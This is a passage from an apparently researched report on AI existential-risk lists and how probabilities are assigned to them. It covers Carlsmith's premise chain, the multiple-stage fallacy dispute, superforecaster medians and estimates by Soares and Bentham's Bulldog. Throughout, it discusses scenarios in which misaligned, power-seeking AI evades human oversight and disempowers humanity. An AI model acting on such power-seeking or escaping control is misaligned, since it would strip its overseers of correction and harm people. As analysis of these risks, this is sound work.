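| Slattery and colleagues | Cause, and separately type of harm | 3 causal variables; 7 domains | Neither; percentages show coverage in the literature |
| EU Code of Practice | What the risk threatens | 5 types, plus 4 specified risks | Neither; companies must estimate probability and severity |

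Where a danger appears in a list depends on how the list is organized. The international report puts cyberattacks under malicious use, the 2023 paper puts them under the AI race, and the Code includes them as one of its four specified risks. Readers can therefore learn little about whether two lists' authors disagree by comparing the headings.

### Event, cause and probability

The word "risk" causes some of the confusion. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes four common meanings. A risk can be an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, or its expected value, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss. In her example, a 1% chance of bad medical advice that would cost $500,000 is an expected loss of $5,000.

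The four main categories in Hendrycks and colleagues' list are all causes, but the entries under them are of different kinds. Malicious use includes bioterrorism, which is an event, and concentration of power, which could itself be an existential catastrophe if it became permanent. The AI race includes autonomous weapons, which the paper describes as a possible "on-ramp" to catastrophe and not necessarily one in themselves. It also includes human enfeeblement, a condition in which people depend on AI and have lost the skills to run civilization. Hendrycks and colleagues also use "the risks" to mean probability when they write that AI assistants could increase "the risks" of a pandemic by orders of magnitude.

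Slattery and colleagues inherited this mixture from their sources. They rejected 87 entries that did not fit their definition of risk, including one labelled only "Governance - Regulation". They also found that sources used the same word for different dangers. "Privacy" might refer to a model that leaks its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. The Code is tidier because it lists 37 potential sources of risk separately (own count), such as poor security or the ability to evade human oversight, and leaves estimating probability as a later task.

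Mixed entries become a problem when someone rates them all for likelihood. Kasirzadeh's example of a risk in the causal sense is insufficient testing of AI models. A panel might reasonably call that "very likely" and a deadly engineered pandemic "unlikely". If the panel then sorted the entries by rating, insufficient testing would rank above the pandemic. As with an AI race, the rating would be for the cause, not for any disaster it leads to.

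### What follows from a list

If a risk list is correct, the kinds of danger it names exist. For some entries, past harm is enough to show that the danger exists. Bengio and colleagues note, for example, that people already use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail. Other entries concern what future systems might do. In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that AI was not yet advanced enough to contribute to every risk they discussed.

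Putting a danger on a list implies nothing about its probability except that it is greater than zero. A one-in-a-billion chance meets that standard. A reader can accept every item on all of these lists and, without contradiction, think either that AI will almost certainly cause a catastrophe or that it almost certainly will not.

The length of a list doesn't show how great the danger is either. The 2025 edition of the international report also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, but the problems they left out still exist. The MIT repository grew from 43 documents to 74 because experts recommended more papers that met its criteria. The count also depends on how entries are divided. The Code combines chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers into one specified risk,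 and listing them separately would give seven specified risks instead of four without changing the danger.

Adding a new route to catastrophe to a list cannot lower the probability that at least one listed route occurs. But it may raise that probability negligibly, or not at all if the existing entries already cover the new one. This gives no reason to think that a list of eight dangers describes a more dangerous world than someone else's list of four.

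A short list isn't a reason for reassurance, either. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their examples of malicious use are only the ones they can foresee, and that AI might help people create dangerous technologies nobody has yet imagined. The Code likewise describes its sources of risk as non-exhaustive.

Most lists also leave open what happens when their entries combine. Kasirzadeh argues that an existential catastrophe might come from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken institutions, markets and social trust, until another shock causes an irreversible collapse. If she is right, asking whether each entry could destroy civilization by itself misses part of the danger. A healthy society might survive disinformation or cyberattacks, but one already damaged by years of both might not.

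### Whether to leave out the numbers

There are good reasons to leave probabilities out of a risk list. Kasirzadeh points out that data on unprecedented risks are scarce or unreliable, and that such complex threats are hard to quantify. Carlsmith found his own estimate unstable even after analyzing a single chain in great detail, and a broad list would need a similar estimate for every entry. If a list put "3%" next to bioterrorism, many readers would remember the number and forget the uncertainty around it.

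Requiring numbers could also shrink the list. A probability needs a well-defined event and usually a deadline, and some dangers have neither. For instance, there is no obvious moment when a gradual loss of human autonomy has "happened". If authors included only risks they could estimate, they would leave out those hardest to define, which aren't necessarily the least likely or least serious. Hendrycks and colleagues want to ask what could go wrong before it does, which doesn't require a probability.

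A list can also attract support from people who would probably never agree on how likely a catastrophe is. More than 100 experts contributed to the international report, with guidance from representatives nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations, including China and the EU. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about existential risk from AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent skeptic of such fears.

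A shared list of risks helps governments with what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society vulnerable. With a shared list, they can start collecting evidence and planning responses while experts still disagree about how likely the risks are.

Agreement that the risk is "significant" may be mostly verbal. Among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, Garfinkel put the probability of catastrophe at 0.4% and Soares put it above 77%. Both could sign a statement that the risk is significant, since even a 0.4% chance of permanently losing most of the future's value is alarming. But their estimates differ by a factor of more than 190 (own arithmetic). The word also doesn't specify whether it describes the probability, the severity, or the product of the two,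 so two people could use it in different senses without noticing that they disagree.

Bengio and colleagues write that governments commissioned their report so that institutions could act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of the risks. A list of risks without likelihoods can't support proportionate action by itself. The report's long list of contributors also doesn't show that they all agree, because the report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual involved, and the international panel provided only technical feedback.

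Vague words therefore seem a poor remedy for false precision, since an estimate can be a range, as the Code allows. Someone who writes "between 0.1% and 10%" admits enormous uncertainty but still openly disagrees with both Soares and Thorstad, whose estimate was 0.00002%. The argument from coverage is stronger. It supports including dangers that nobody knows how to quantify, though it doesn't require leaving numbers off the others. In a partly numbered list, it would have to be clear that a missing number doesn't mean zero.

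### A 2020 survey that added numbers

Some researchers had tried to assign probabilities to a list of scenarios before any of these lists appeared. Earlier surveys had mostly asked how likely a catastrophe was. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a 2012–2014 survey by Müller and Bostrom. People in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of one at about 20%, while technical AI researchers put it at about 7%. These figures don't show what the respondents thought would go wrong.

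Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked which scenarios were most likely, partly to help researchers decide which to study further. In August 2020 they sent an online survey to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, either independently or at organizations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy. Of these, 75 (56%) responded.

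Respondents were asked to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and to give probabilities for what had happened. In three of the named scenarios, either a single superintelligent system or many AI systems took control from humans. The others were war and deliberate misuse, and there was also an "Other" option. Respondents gave 26% of the probability to war and misuse together and 25% to "Other", which leaves about 49% for the three takeover scenarios (own arithmetic).

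All of these percentages assume that the catastrophe has happened, so they show the relative weight of the scenarios and not how dangerous AI is. If two respondents both gave war and misuse a 26% share, that share would amount to a 1.3% risk for one who thinks the total risk is 5% and a 13% risk for one who thinks it is 50% (own arithmetic). The group figures also don't show how individuals differed, since a 26% share could come from everyone answering 26% or from about a quarter of respondents being nearly certain of war or misuse.

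The large share for "Other" suggests that the named scenarios were incomplete, though perhaps less so than the number implies, because some respondents who described their "Other" scenario gave a variation on one of the three takeovers. In the discussion under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the researchers acknowledged that the scenarios were not fully mutually exclusive and said to treat the results only as "signposts".

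One commenter also objected that the survey combined catastrophes from too much use of AI with catastrophes from too little. The researchers confirmed this and defended it, arguing that in both cases humanity could have avoided the disaster by making different decisions about AI. But they conceded that their instructions should have made this clear. Some respondents may therefore have answered a broader question than others.

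The sample also limits what the results show. The survey went to 135 people who already worked on the dangers of AI, and 60 of them didn't reply. The answers date from more than two years before ChatGPT, so they are best read as a record of what one research community thought in 2020.

The survey also cannot test the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that AI races are the most likely cause of existential catastrophe, because its options describe what happens in the catastrophe rather than why it happens. Companies racing each other could deploy a system that takes over, and countries racing each other could start a war. Someone who agreed with Hendrycks and colleagues could therefore have put most of their probability on any of the named scenarios.

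## Whether long chains push estimates too low

An author who uses a premise chain commits to a probability, and critics argue that this probability tends to be too low. They say someone can assign a sensible-looking probability to each condition, multiply correctly, and still end up far below the right answer because there are so many conditions. They call this error the multiple stage fallacy. Others deny that it is a fallacy, so *multiple-stage critique* is a more neutral name for the claim. If the critique is right, Carlsmith's 5% may reflect his decision to use six premises as much as his views about AI.

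The standard example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, which Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* in March 2016. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares also works. In August 2015 Silver had listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the following March Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of the nomination at that point, while prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump went on to win it.

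One surprise proves little about a 2% forecast, because events with a 2% probability happen once in 50 times. Yudkowsky grants that a low estimate in 2015 might have been reasonable, but he objects to the 25%. Replacing it with the market's 74% only raises the original estimate from 1.6% to 4.6% (own arithmetic). Anyone who thinks Silver should have started much higher than 4.6% must also dispute his estimates for the first four stages.

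Yudkowsky blames three habits for estimates that are too low. People update too little on the assumption that the earlier stages have happened, they avoid probabilities near 100%, and they forget that the outcome could happen without one of the stages. Carlsmith cites him and lists much the same worries about his own report. Correcting one habit doesn't correct the others.

### Updating too little on the earlier premises

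Suppose a jar contains beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with each color equally likely. Someone who multiplies 1/3 by itself 100 times will conclude that the probability of drawing 100 blue beans is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The right answer is 1/3, because if the first bean is blue, the rest are too, so every later factor in the chain is 1.

Few people would make that mistake with a jar, but it is easier to make when the earlier premises are only partial evidence about the later ones. In an invented case, a dangerous technology will arrive in either a careless world, where each of six safeguards has a 90% chance of failing, or a careful one, where each has a 10% chance. The two worlds are equally likely, and within each world the failures are independent. If we don't know which world we are in, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying those six probabilities gives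 1.6%. But the probability that all six fail is about 27%, nearly all of it from the careless world.

In this case, the correct probabilities of failure are 50%, 82% and 89% for the first three safeguards and about 90% for each of the last three, which multiply to about 27%. Once two safeguards have failed, we can be nearly sure that the world is careless. An estimator who knows about conditional probability but adjusts only halfway might use 50% for the first safeguard and 70% for each of the others. None of those numbers looks foolish, but they multiply to 8%, less than a third of the right answer.

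Yudkowsky thinks people usually adjust their estimates too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through it. In August 2015 Silver could suppose that Trump had won four stages, but he would have learned much more from watching Trump win them.

Carlsmith accepts that his premises could share underlying causes. In written replies to comments by Soares, he suggests that AI capabilities might advance very quickly, civilization might be generally incompetent, or Yudkowsky might be "right about stuff in general". But he doubts that all the premises are closely linked. How hard alignment is, for instance, seems to have little to do with when advanced AI arrives or how well society responds. He also proposes turning an important common cause into a premise of its own. A forecaster who suspects that Trump is a much better campaigner than he looks should estimate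 that probability directly, and then also count the cases in which Trump wins without being one. In the invented case, the forecaster would give the careless world 50% and each failure within it 90%, and would get the right answer without any difficult updating.

### Avoiding probabilities near 100%

Even an estimator who updates correctly may be reluctant to write down a very high number. If they think each of six stages is 90% likely but write 80% to sound modest, their total falls from 53% to 26%.

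The effect grows with the number of stages. If an event has a true probability of 90% and we divide it into 24 stages, the stages have to average 99.6%. Giving each stage 95%, which already sounds confident, reduces the total to 29%. Yudkowsky adds that a skeptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

He thinks people who have read about overconfidence are especially vulnerable. The market price of 74% in March 2016 required something like a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win at the convention. Without the market, those figures might have sounded reckless. One commenter on the post was unpersuaded and worried much more about people trusting oversimplified models than about people being too timid.

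In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares turns this point into a rule of thumb. If people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps, their answers will drift toward 50% and the total toward 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1 in 64, or about 1.5%, for six steps, and 1 in 8, or 12.5%, for the three-premise version in Carlsmith's appendix. Soares notes that Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of these figures, and worries that the report's probabilities are "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy".

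The rule fits Carlsmith's numbers less well than this suggests. If his answers depended mainly on the number of steps, his three-premise total should have been about eight times his six-premise total, but both were about 5%. Even allowing for his effort to keep the two consistent, the 5% can't be read as an average of two distorted results. In his replies, Carlsmith says that three premises seem close to the minimum, since advanced AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. He thinks reasonable people can be uncertain about each for largely separate reasons.

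Soares tested the effect on himself. His answers for the three-premise version multiply to 77%. He then guessed that the six-premise version would give him a lower total, and quickly assigned 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. The total fell, as he expected, but by about a tenth rather than by a factor of eight. He was also willing to write 100% twice, which most people are not.

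The critique was also part of Kokotajlo's reason for stating 65% when his own answers multiply to about 44%. When someone's probabilities are already high, a small increase in each can close that gap. His six answers have a geometric mean of about 87%, and raising that mean to 93% would give 65% (own arithmetic). Few people could tell by introspection whether they are 87% or 93% sure of a claim about future AI.

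### Leaving out routes to the same outcome

The remaining habit is to forget catastrophes that happen even though a premise is false, which are the reason Carlsmith calls his total a lower bound. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(all premises true and catastrophe) + P(at least one premise false and catastrophe).

Suppose a burglar plans to enter a house by climbing the fence, forcing the back door and avoiding the dog, and each step has a 50% chance of success if the earlier ones succeed. Multiplying the steps gives a 12.5% chance of getting in. If the burglar could also steal a key, with a 10% chance of getting in that way when the first plan fails, the total rises to about 21%. A chain that leaves out the key therefore underestimates the chance of a burglary, even if every number in it is correct.

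Only part of the roughly 95% of probability outside Carlsmith's chain seems to leave much room for missing routes to catastrophe. Futures in which nobody can build the relevant systems by 2070 account for 35 percentage points, and it is hard to see how such systems could take power by then. Carlsmith adds that almost any story of catastrophe from power-seeking AI includes his last three premises, which are great damage, the disempowerment of humanity and a disastrous result. That leaves futures in which the systems are possible but the incentives are weak or alignment is fairly easy, which make up about 44% of the total probability on his numbers. If 2% to 5% of these futures ended in catastrophe anyway, the estimate would rise by one or two percentage points, which is the adjustment he suggests. Doubling the estimate would require catastrophe in nearly 12% of them (own arithmetic).

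Soares expects the routes that the chain leaves out to add more risk. Besides accidental deployment, he mentions "weird and surprising violations" of Carlsmith's conditions in general. Carlsmith replies that he doesn't think such cases account for more than half of the risk. Soares also believes, more broadly, that humanity could fail in many separate ways, which would make any single chain a poor guide to the total risk.

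### The case for working in stages

Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically valid. The chain rule is an identity, so correct values give the correct answer. The critique has to be about the values that people actually put in. Several readers of Yudkowsky's post complained that the word "fallacy" blurs this distinction, since it lets a critic dismiss a list of stages without finding an error in it.

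Yudkowsky made this complaint most strongly about his second example, a calculation by the blogger Jeff Kaufman that he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman was trying to work out whether it was worth paying for cryonics, in which a company freezes people after death in the hope that someone will later revive them. He listed about 30 things that could go wrong.

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answers each charge. His probabilities were conditional, as he explained in a footnote. For instance, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business assumed that society had not collapsed first. He could think of no serious alternative route to revival, and he puts the chance of warming up a frozen body directly below 0.1% because the chemicals used in freezing are so toxic. He was also not a motivated skeptic, since he had chosen a threshold in advance and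 would have signed up if the result had exceeded it. He concedes one fault in his first version, which contained several categories for "other" problems that together gave a 75% chance of failure. He corrected this after other people pointed it out.

He also concedes that imagining many earlier successes is difficult, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post explained how this difficulty might affect the cryonics estimate. Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance that the early steps, getting frozen and staying frozen, would go well. If they did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become large and successful, and in that world people would be more likely to develop revival technology. Adjusting all 30 figures for every such explanation would be daunting. The commenter concluded that the method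 makes it hard to avoid setting the later probabilities too low, but did not conclude that Kaufman was badly wrong.

Kaufman thinks the method works well in general. He points out that businesses routinely use it to predict how many people who see an advertisement will end up buying the product. They estimate the share who pass each step and multiply, which he says does much better than guessing the overall share. The example shows that using stages is not a flaw in itself, but advertising is a favorable case because a business can measure the conditional probabilities directly, by counting how many customers who reached one step went on to the next. Nobody can measure how often a trillion dollars of damage from misaligned AI would lead to the next step in the chain.

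Experience from forecasting tournaments is more relevant, though anecdotal. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, recalled that its top forecasters used this approach all the time. Other forecasters say it helps because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. After a border clash, for example, war feels likely, and asking what would have to happen in between lowers the estimate. These chains usually have fewer steps than Carlsmith's, and the questions are settled within months or years, so forecasters learn how accurate they were.

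Carlsmith himself replies more generally that compressing an argument into one or two premises can hide how many things it requires, so a reader may accept a scenario without noticing its conditions. He adds that some claims do need many conditions, such as the claim that next New Year's Day you will be hit by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. Leaving those conditions unlisted doesn't make the claim more likely. Carlsmith thinks each argument has a "true conjunctiveness", and that the skill lies in dividing it into exactly as many parts as it has.

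He also points out that a bias in one method does not show that another method is better. Someone who abandons the chain still needs an estimate, usually from judging the conclusion directly, and that judgment may be biased too. This seems right, and it rules out the strongest version of the critique. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a website that explains technical ideas, cautiously calls the fallacy "purported" but quotes Yudkowsky's advice that nobody should use the method, because "It's a doomed methodology." To support that advice, Yudkowsky would need to show that the alternatives do better, and one famous failure by Silver isn't enough to show that.

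### Correlated answers among Carlsmith's reviewers

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, defends the critique and argues that estimates come out too low because people underestimate how correlated the premises are. According to the post, people who defend the critique usually give the wrong reason, which is that the chain omits other routes to the catastrophe. These routes multiply quickly in principle, since five premises can be true or false in 32 combinations and only one has every premise true. The post considers the omission fairly small in practice, because the premises are usually likely to be true if the catastrophe happens.

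The evidence comes from the reviewers' answers to Carlsmith's survey. The analysis converts each probability to log-odds, a scale that spreads out values near 0% and 100%, and measures how strongly reviewers' answers to each pair of premises rise and fall together. The six premises form 15 pairs, 13 of which had positive correlations. If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, the chance of 13 or more being positive would be about 0.4%.

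The post says that readers should put almost no trust in this calculation. The 15 correlations are not independent, because they all come from the same few people. The probability of the data under the chance hypothesis is also not the probability that the hypothesis is true. And the author admits wondering whether the post would have included the result if it had come out the other way. Another problem is that Soares gave single figures for several premises at once, so the analysis divided them evenly, which gave him 97% to 98% for five premises in a row. In a group of about a dozen, one person with uniformly high answers can make many of the correlations positive.

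The pattern, if real, shows that people who worry about one premise tend to worry about others, but it doesn't directly show that any reviewer failed to update. The post connects the two by proposing that a few broad intuitions influence many answers. Someone who expects sudden jumps in technology may think alignment is harder to achieve and disempowerment more likely. Someone who thinks incentives are powerful may assign high probabilities both to the systems being built and to their being deployed carelessly. If the early premises come true, that supports those intuitions, so the later probabilities should rise.

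Two of the reviewers' answers show how much this might matter. Kokotajlo's multiply to 44% and Garfinkel's to 0.4%. Suppose you think each reviewer is equally likely to have the right picture. Your estimate should then be halfway between their totals, which is 22%. But if you average their answers to each premise and multiply the averages, you get about 8%. This is too low because it weights the two reviewers equally at every premise, even though the earlier premises coming true would be evidence for Kokotajlo's picture. He gives the first three premises a joint probability of 52% and Garfinkel gives them 4%, so if all three came true, you should be about 94% confident in Kokotajlo's picture and should mostly use his numbers for the rest (own arithmetic).

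The post argues that this kind of updating is especially hard because we may not understand the view that is winning. It compares this to losing money by betting against Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday you would hesitate to bet against Boeing, even if you had independent reasons for each trade. You would have learned to trust the market, but you still wouldn't understand how it sets prices or have a better way to value companies yourself.

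There is a mathematical counterpart in the theory of logical induction, which describes an idealized reasoner that assigns probabilities to statements and improves them over time. Suppose a reasonably fast procedure produces a series of statements ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on that are consistent with what the reasoner takes as given. If Pₙ is the reasoner's probability at step *n*, then

Pₙ(ψₙ₊₁ | ψ₁ and ψ₂ and … and ψₙ) → 1 as *n* grows.

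If the reasoner assumes that the procedure has been right every time so far, they become nearly certain that it will be right next time, whatever they would have thought of the next statement alone. This result supports the direction of the critique, but it concerns the limit of a very long series. It gives no figure for how much anyone should adjust their estimate after three premises about AI.

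### Good Judgment's panel of superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, to assign probabilities to Carlsmith's premises. The FTX Future Fund started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed. The forecasters first worked alone on almost the same survey that the earlier reviewers had completed. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a shared platform, where the forecasters could challenge one another and change their answers. Other superforecasters also added forecasts there. After a final round in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest answers.

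| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters' median (May 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall probability | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first half of the chain and far more optimistic about the second. Their medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his figure, and for the last three to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his (own arithmetic). Carlsmith says he has moved only somewhat toward their view. He found their written arguments unpersuasive, is unsure how well their skill carries over to questions about the distant future, and regards the last premise as largely a matter of ethics.

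The stated 1% is five times the product of the medians. This gap is consistent with the bias described in the critique, but a gap of this size can also arise without bias, because the premise medians and the median total may come from different people. Suppose three forecasters consider two premises. One says 10% and 90%, another says 90% and 10%, and the last says 15% and 15%. Their totals are 9%, 9% and 2.25%, so the median total is 9%. The median for each premise is 15%, so the product of the medians is 2.25%. The gap is fourfold even though everyone multiplied correctly. If the last forecaster had said 80% and 80%, the product of the medians would have been 64% and the median total still 9%, so the gap can go in either direction.

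To look for the bias, we would have to compare each forecaster's product with a direct estimate by the same person. Good Judgment's survey included a question about whether forecasters' products differed from the probabilities they would have given directly, and in which direction. The question included an explanation of the worry that forecasters might fail to condition on the earlier premises or might avoid extreme probabilities. The answers are in the individual forecasters' reviews, but Carlsmith gave no tally of them when he reported the results. Even a full tally would be a weak test, because a forecaster who has just multiplied six numbers can hardly give a direct estimate that isn't influenced by the product.

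The forecasters don't seem to have kept to the middle of the scale either. Their 5% for disempowerment lowers the product most. If that figure is wrong, it is more likely because they failed to update, and they may not have fully imagined a world that had already let AI do a trillion dollars of damage. Soares argues that AI able to do that much damage would probably be able to kill everyone, since the range of abilities in between is narrow. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this and wrote that he was considering changing his own 40% to reflect a closer link between the two. Others may think that an accident that large would provoke an enormous response, in which case 5% could be a sound conditional probability.

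The panel also answered a broader question. They put the probability of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6% if AGI arrives by 2070, and the probability of AGI by 2070 at 40%, which makes about 2.4% for both (own arithmetic). That is higher than 1%, as it should be, because the question allowed 130 more years and did not require Carlsmith's premises.

### Experiments in which people overestimate conjunctions

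Psychologists have found the opposite bias when people judge a combination of events as a whole. Maya Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, let people choose which of two events to bet on. They could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, or on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, with the marble replaced after each draw. Most people preferred the seven draws, although this was the worse bet, with a probability of 0.9⁷, or about 48%. A common explanation is that people start from the 90% and do not adjust downward far enough for the number of draws.

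Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that a plausible story can make the error larger. They asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the year ahead. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, since it is one way for the first to happen. Yet the average estimates were about 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion gave a reason for the break in relations and made it easier to picture.

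These results weaken the critique's assumption that a chain should be judged against a direct estimate. In Bates's survey, for example, the average direct estimate of catastrophe was somewhat higher than the product of the average answers. This gap could mean that the product is too low, as the multiple-stage critique holds, or that the direct estimate is too high because a vivid scenario swayed people, as Tversky and Kahneman's work might suggest.

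But the experiments do not refute the critique, because they test for a different error. Bar-Hillel's subjects knew the chance of each draw, and the draws were independent, so they had no updating to do. They went wrong by combining the numbers intuitively, which explicit multiplication corrects. The critique is that people multiply the wrong numbers. The same person could easily make both errors, overestimating a detailed scenario when judging it whole and underestimating it when judging it in stages. Arbital adds that knowing about the experiments may make the underestimate worse, because readers who have learned to distrust conjunctions will find a long list of stages more persuasive than they should.

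### The dispute over Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6%

A recent argument about a five-stage estimate illustrates the critique. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In a review of the book, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog estimated the danger by listing five ways humanity might escape it and giving each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had failed. The last two columns are this report's own calculations.

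| Way of escaping | Chance that it works | Chance that it fails | Chance that all so far fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| They are unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

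Bentham's Bulldog finds his 2.6% estimate alarming. He calls it insane that the odds of AI killing everyone or taking the world out of human hands are as high as one in fifty, and he wants much more work on alignment. He also anticipates the charge of the multiple stage fallacy, and agrees that people can make almost anything look improbable by adding stages with false modesty, but says they also forget to multiply when they should. He says he estimated each stage on the explicit assumption that the earlier ways of avoiding disaster had failed. He also thinks his stages differ from Silver's, because a candidate who has passed three stages will probably pass the rest, whereas a world with misaligned AI might still avoid disaster.

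Max Harms, who works on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accuses Bentham's Bulldog of the fallacy anyway, in all three of Yudkowsky's forms. Calling the numbers conditional, he argues, doesn't make them so. He objects most sharply to Bentham's Bulldog taking "the outside view" on each step, which means judging it by how uncertain such claims usually are. Harms thinks this makes no sense deep inside a chain, where the estimator is supposed to be imagining a very specific world. Suppose we ask whether humanity will survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and answer 99% by default every time. The chance of extinction comes out at 63%, only because we repeated the default a hundred times. In that example the careless chain makes the danger look larger, so the error does not always push estimates of risk too low.

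Harms also lists routes to catastrophe that the five stages miss. People could misuse an AI that obeys them, one rogue system could hold the world hostage even if the great majority were safe, or humans could gradually lose influence as they compete with machines. As Harms acknowledges, Bentham's Bulldog had considered misuse and given it 8%, more than three times his 2.6% for misalignment. Leaving misuse out of the 2.6% therefore limits what that figure covers but does not show that he underestimated AI danger as a whole. He gave no separate figure for the other routes.

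The charge of insufficient updating is more serious, and it applies mainly to the two stages about alignment. His figures for those stages imply a 91% chance that at least one method will make superintelligent AI safe. But if ordinary training fails, alignment has turned out to be harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, and that should lower his confidence in the better methods. If their chance of failing were then 60% instead of 30%, his total would double to 5.2%. If the chance of failing to shut the systems down were also 60%, because the same institutions had already failed to make them safe, the total would be 7.8% (own arithmetic).

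Whether he should make those changes depends on why ordinary training would fail. He might reply that the second 70% already accounts for that failure, and that he would otherwise have been even more optimistic about the better methods. Harms expects both approaches to struggle because he thinks human values are complex and fragile and that no existing AI is really aligned, however friendly it seems. A reader who agrees with Harms will find the second 70% far too high.

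## Whether catastrophe or survival needs more things to happen

Bentham's Bulldog asked how humanity might avoid catastrophe, while Carlsmith asked what would have to go wrong. The two approaches are closely related, because negating a chain of premises produces a list of ways to escape. If a catastrophe needs A, B and C, humanity avoids it when any one of them is false. Likewise, if survival needs X, Y and Z, the failure of any one is enough for catastrophe. Researchers disagree about which outcome has more requirements, and some of that disagreement is only about wording.

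### Negating Carlsmith's chain

In the flood example, the town center floods with a probability of 0.18. It stays dry if there is no heavy rain (0.5), if there is heavy rain but no overflow (0.3), or if the levee overflows but the water stops short (0.02). These add up to 0.82, which is 1 − 0.18. Sorting the dry weeks by the first condition that fails ensures that no week is counted twice.

Carlsmith did the same with his own argument. His positively worded version describes ways of avoiding the scenario, and their probabilities total about 95%, the complement of his 5% for the scenario itself. The table sorts the futures in which the scenario doesn't happen by the first of his six premises that turns out false (our calculations from his original numbers).

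| How the chain first breaks | Share of all futures |
|---|---|
| Nobody can feasibly build APS systems by 2070 | 35% |
| They can, but there are no strong incentives to do so | 13% |
| There are incentives, but safe systems are not much harder to build | 31.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build, but no trillion-dollar failure follows | 7.3% |
| There is such a failure, but humanity keeps or regains power | 8.1% |
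| Humanity loses power permanently, but this is not a catastrophe | 0.3% |
| Total | 94.9% |

The rewording adds no information, but it makes the 95% easier to interpret. More than a third of it comes from futures in which the dangerous technology doesn't arrive in time, so that share is reassuring about the deadline more than about human competence. Only about eight points depend on people recovering from a disaster that is already under way. The 95% is also the chance of avoiding this particular scenario rather than the overall chance of surviving AI.

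A consistent person gets the same total from both wordings, but real people may not be consistent. Someone who gives a 40% chance that alignment is much harder should give a 60% chance that it isn't, but they might say 50% when asked the positive question. If they also gave a 25% chance of avoiding a trillion-dollar failure instead of 35%, and a 50% chance of avoiding disempowerment instead of 60%, the risk would rise from 5.1% to 9.3% with Carlsmith's other numbers unchanged (own arithmetic). Carlsmith's two versions agree, but someone new to his premises might be less consistent. Readers can try both wordings and check whether each pair of answers adds up to 100%.

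### Soares's case that survival is the narrow target

Carlsmith's format can make catastrophe look like the outcome that needs many things to happen. Soares thinks survival is that outcome, because most possible outcomes are ruin. He wrote his post because people kept telling him that he seemed to be predicting a narrow outcome when he predicted ruin.

He groups the things that have to go right under three headings. First, the world has to permit a good outcome. There must be some way of using early AGI that prevents the world from being destroyed, a leading organization must know about it and accept it, that organization must have enough time, and governments must not interfere. Second, researchers have to solve technical alignment, which means noticing every lethal problem early enough to fix it and doing much of the work before there is an AGI to study. Third, the organization that builds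 AGI has to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, without splitting up or leaking its technology.

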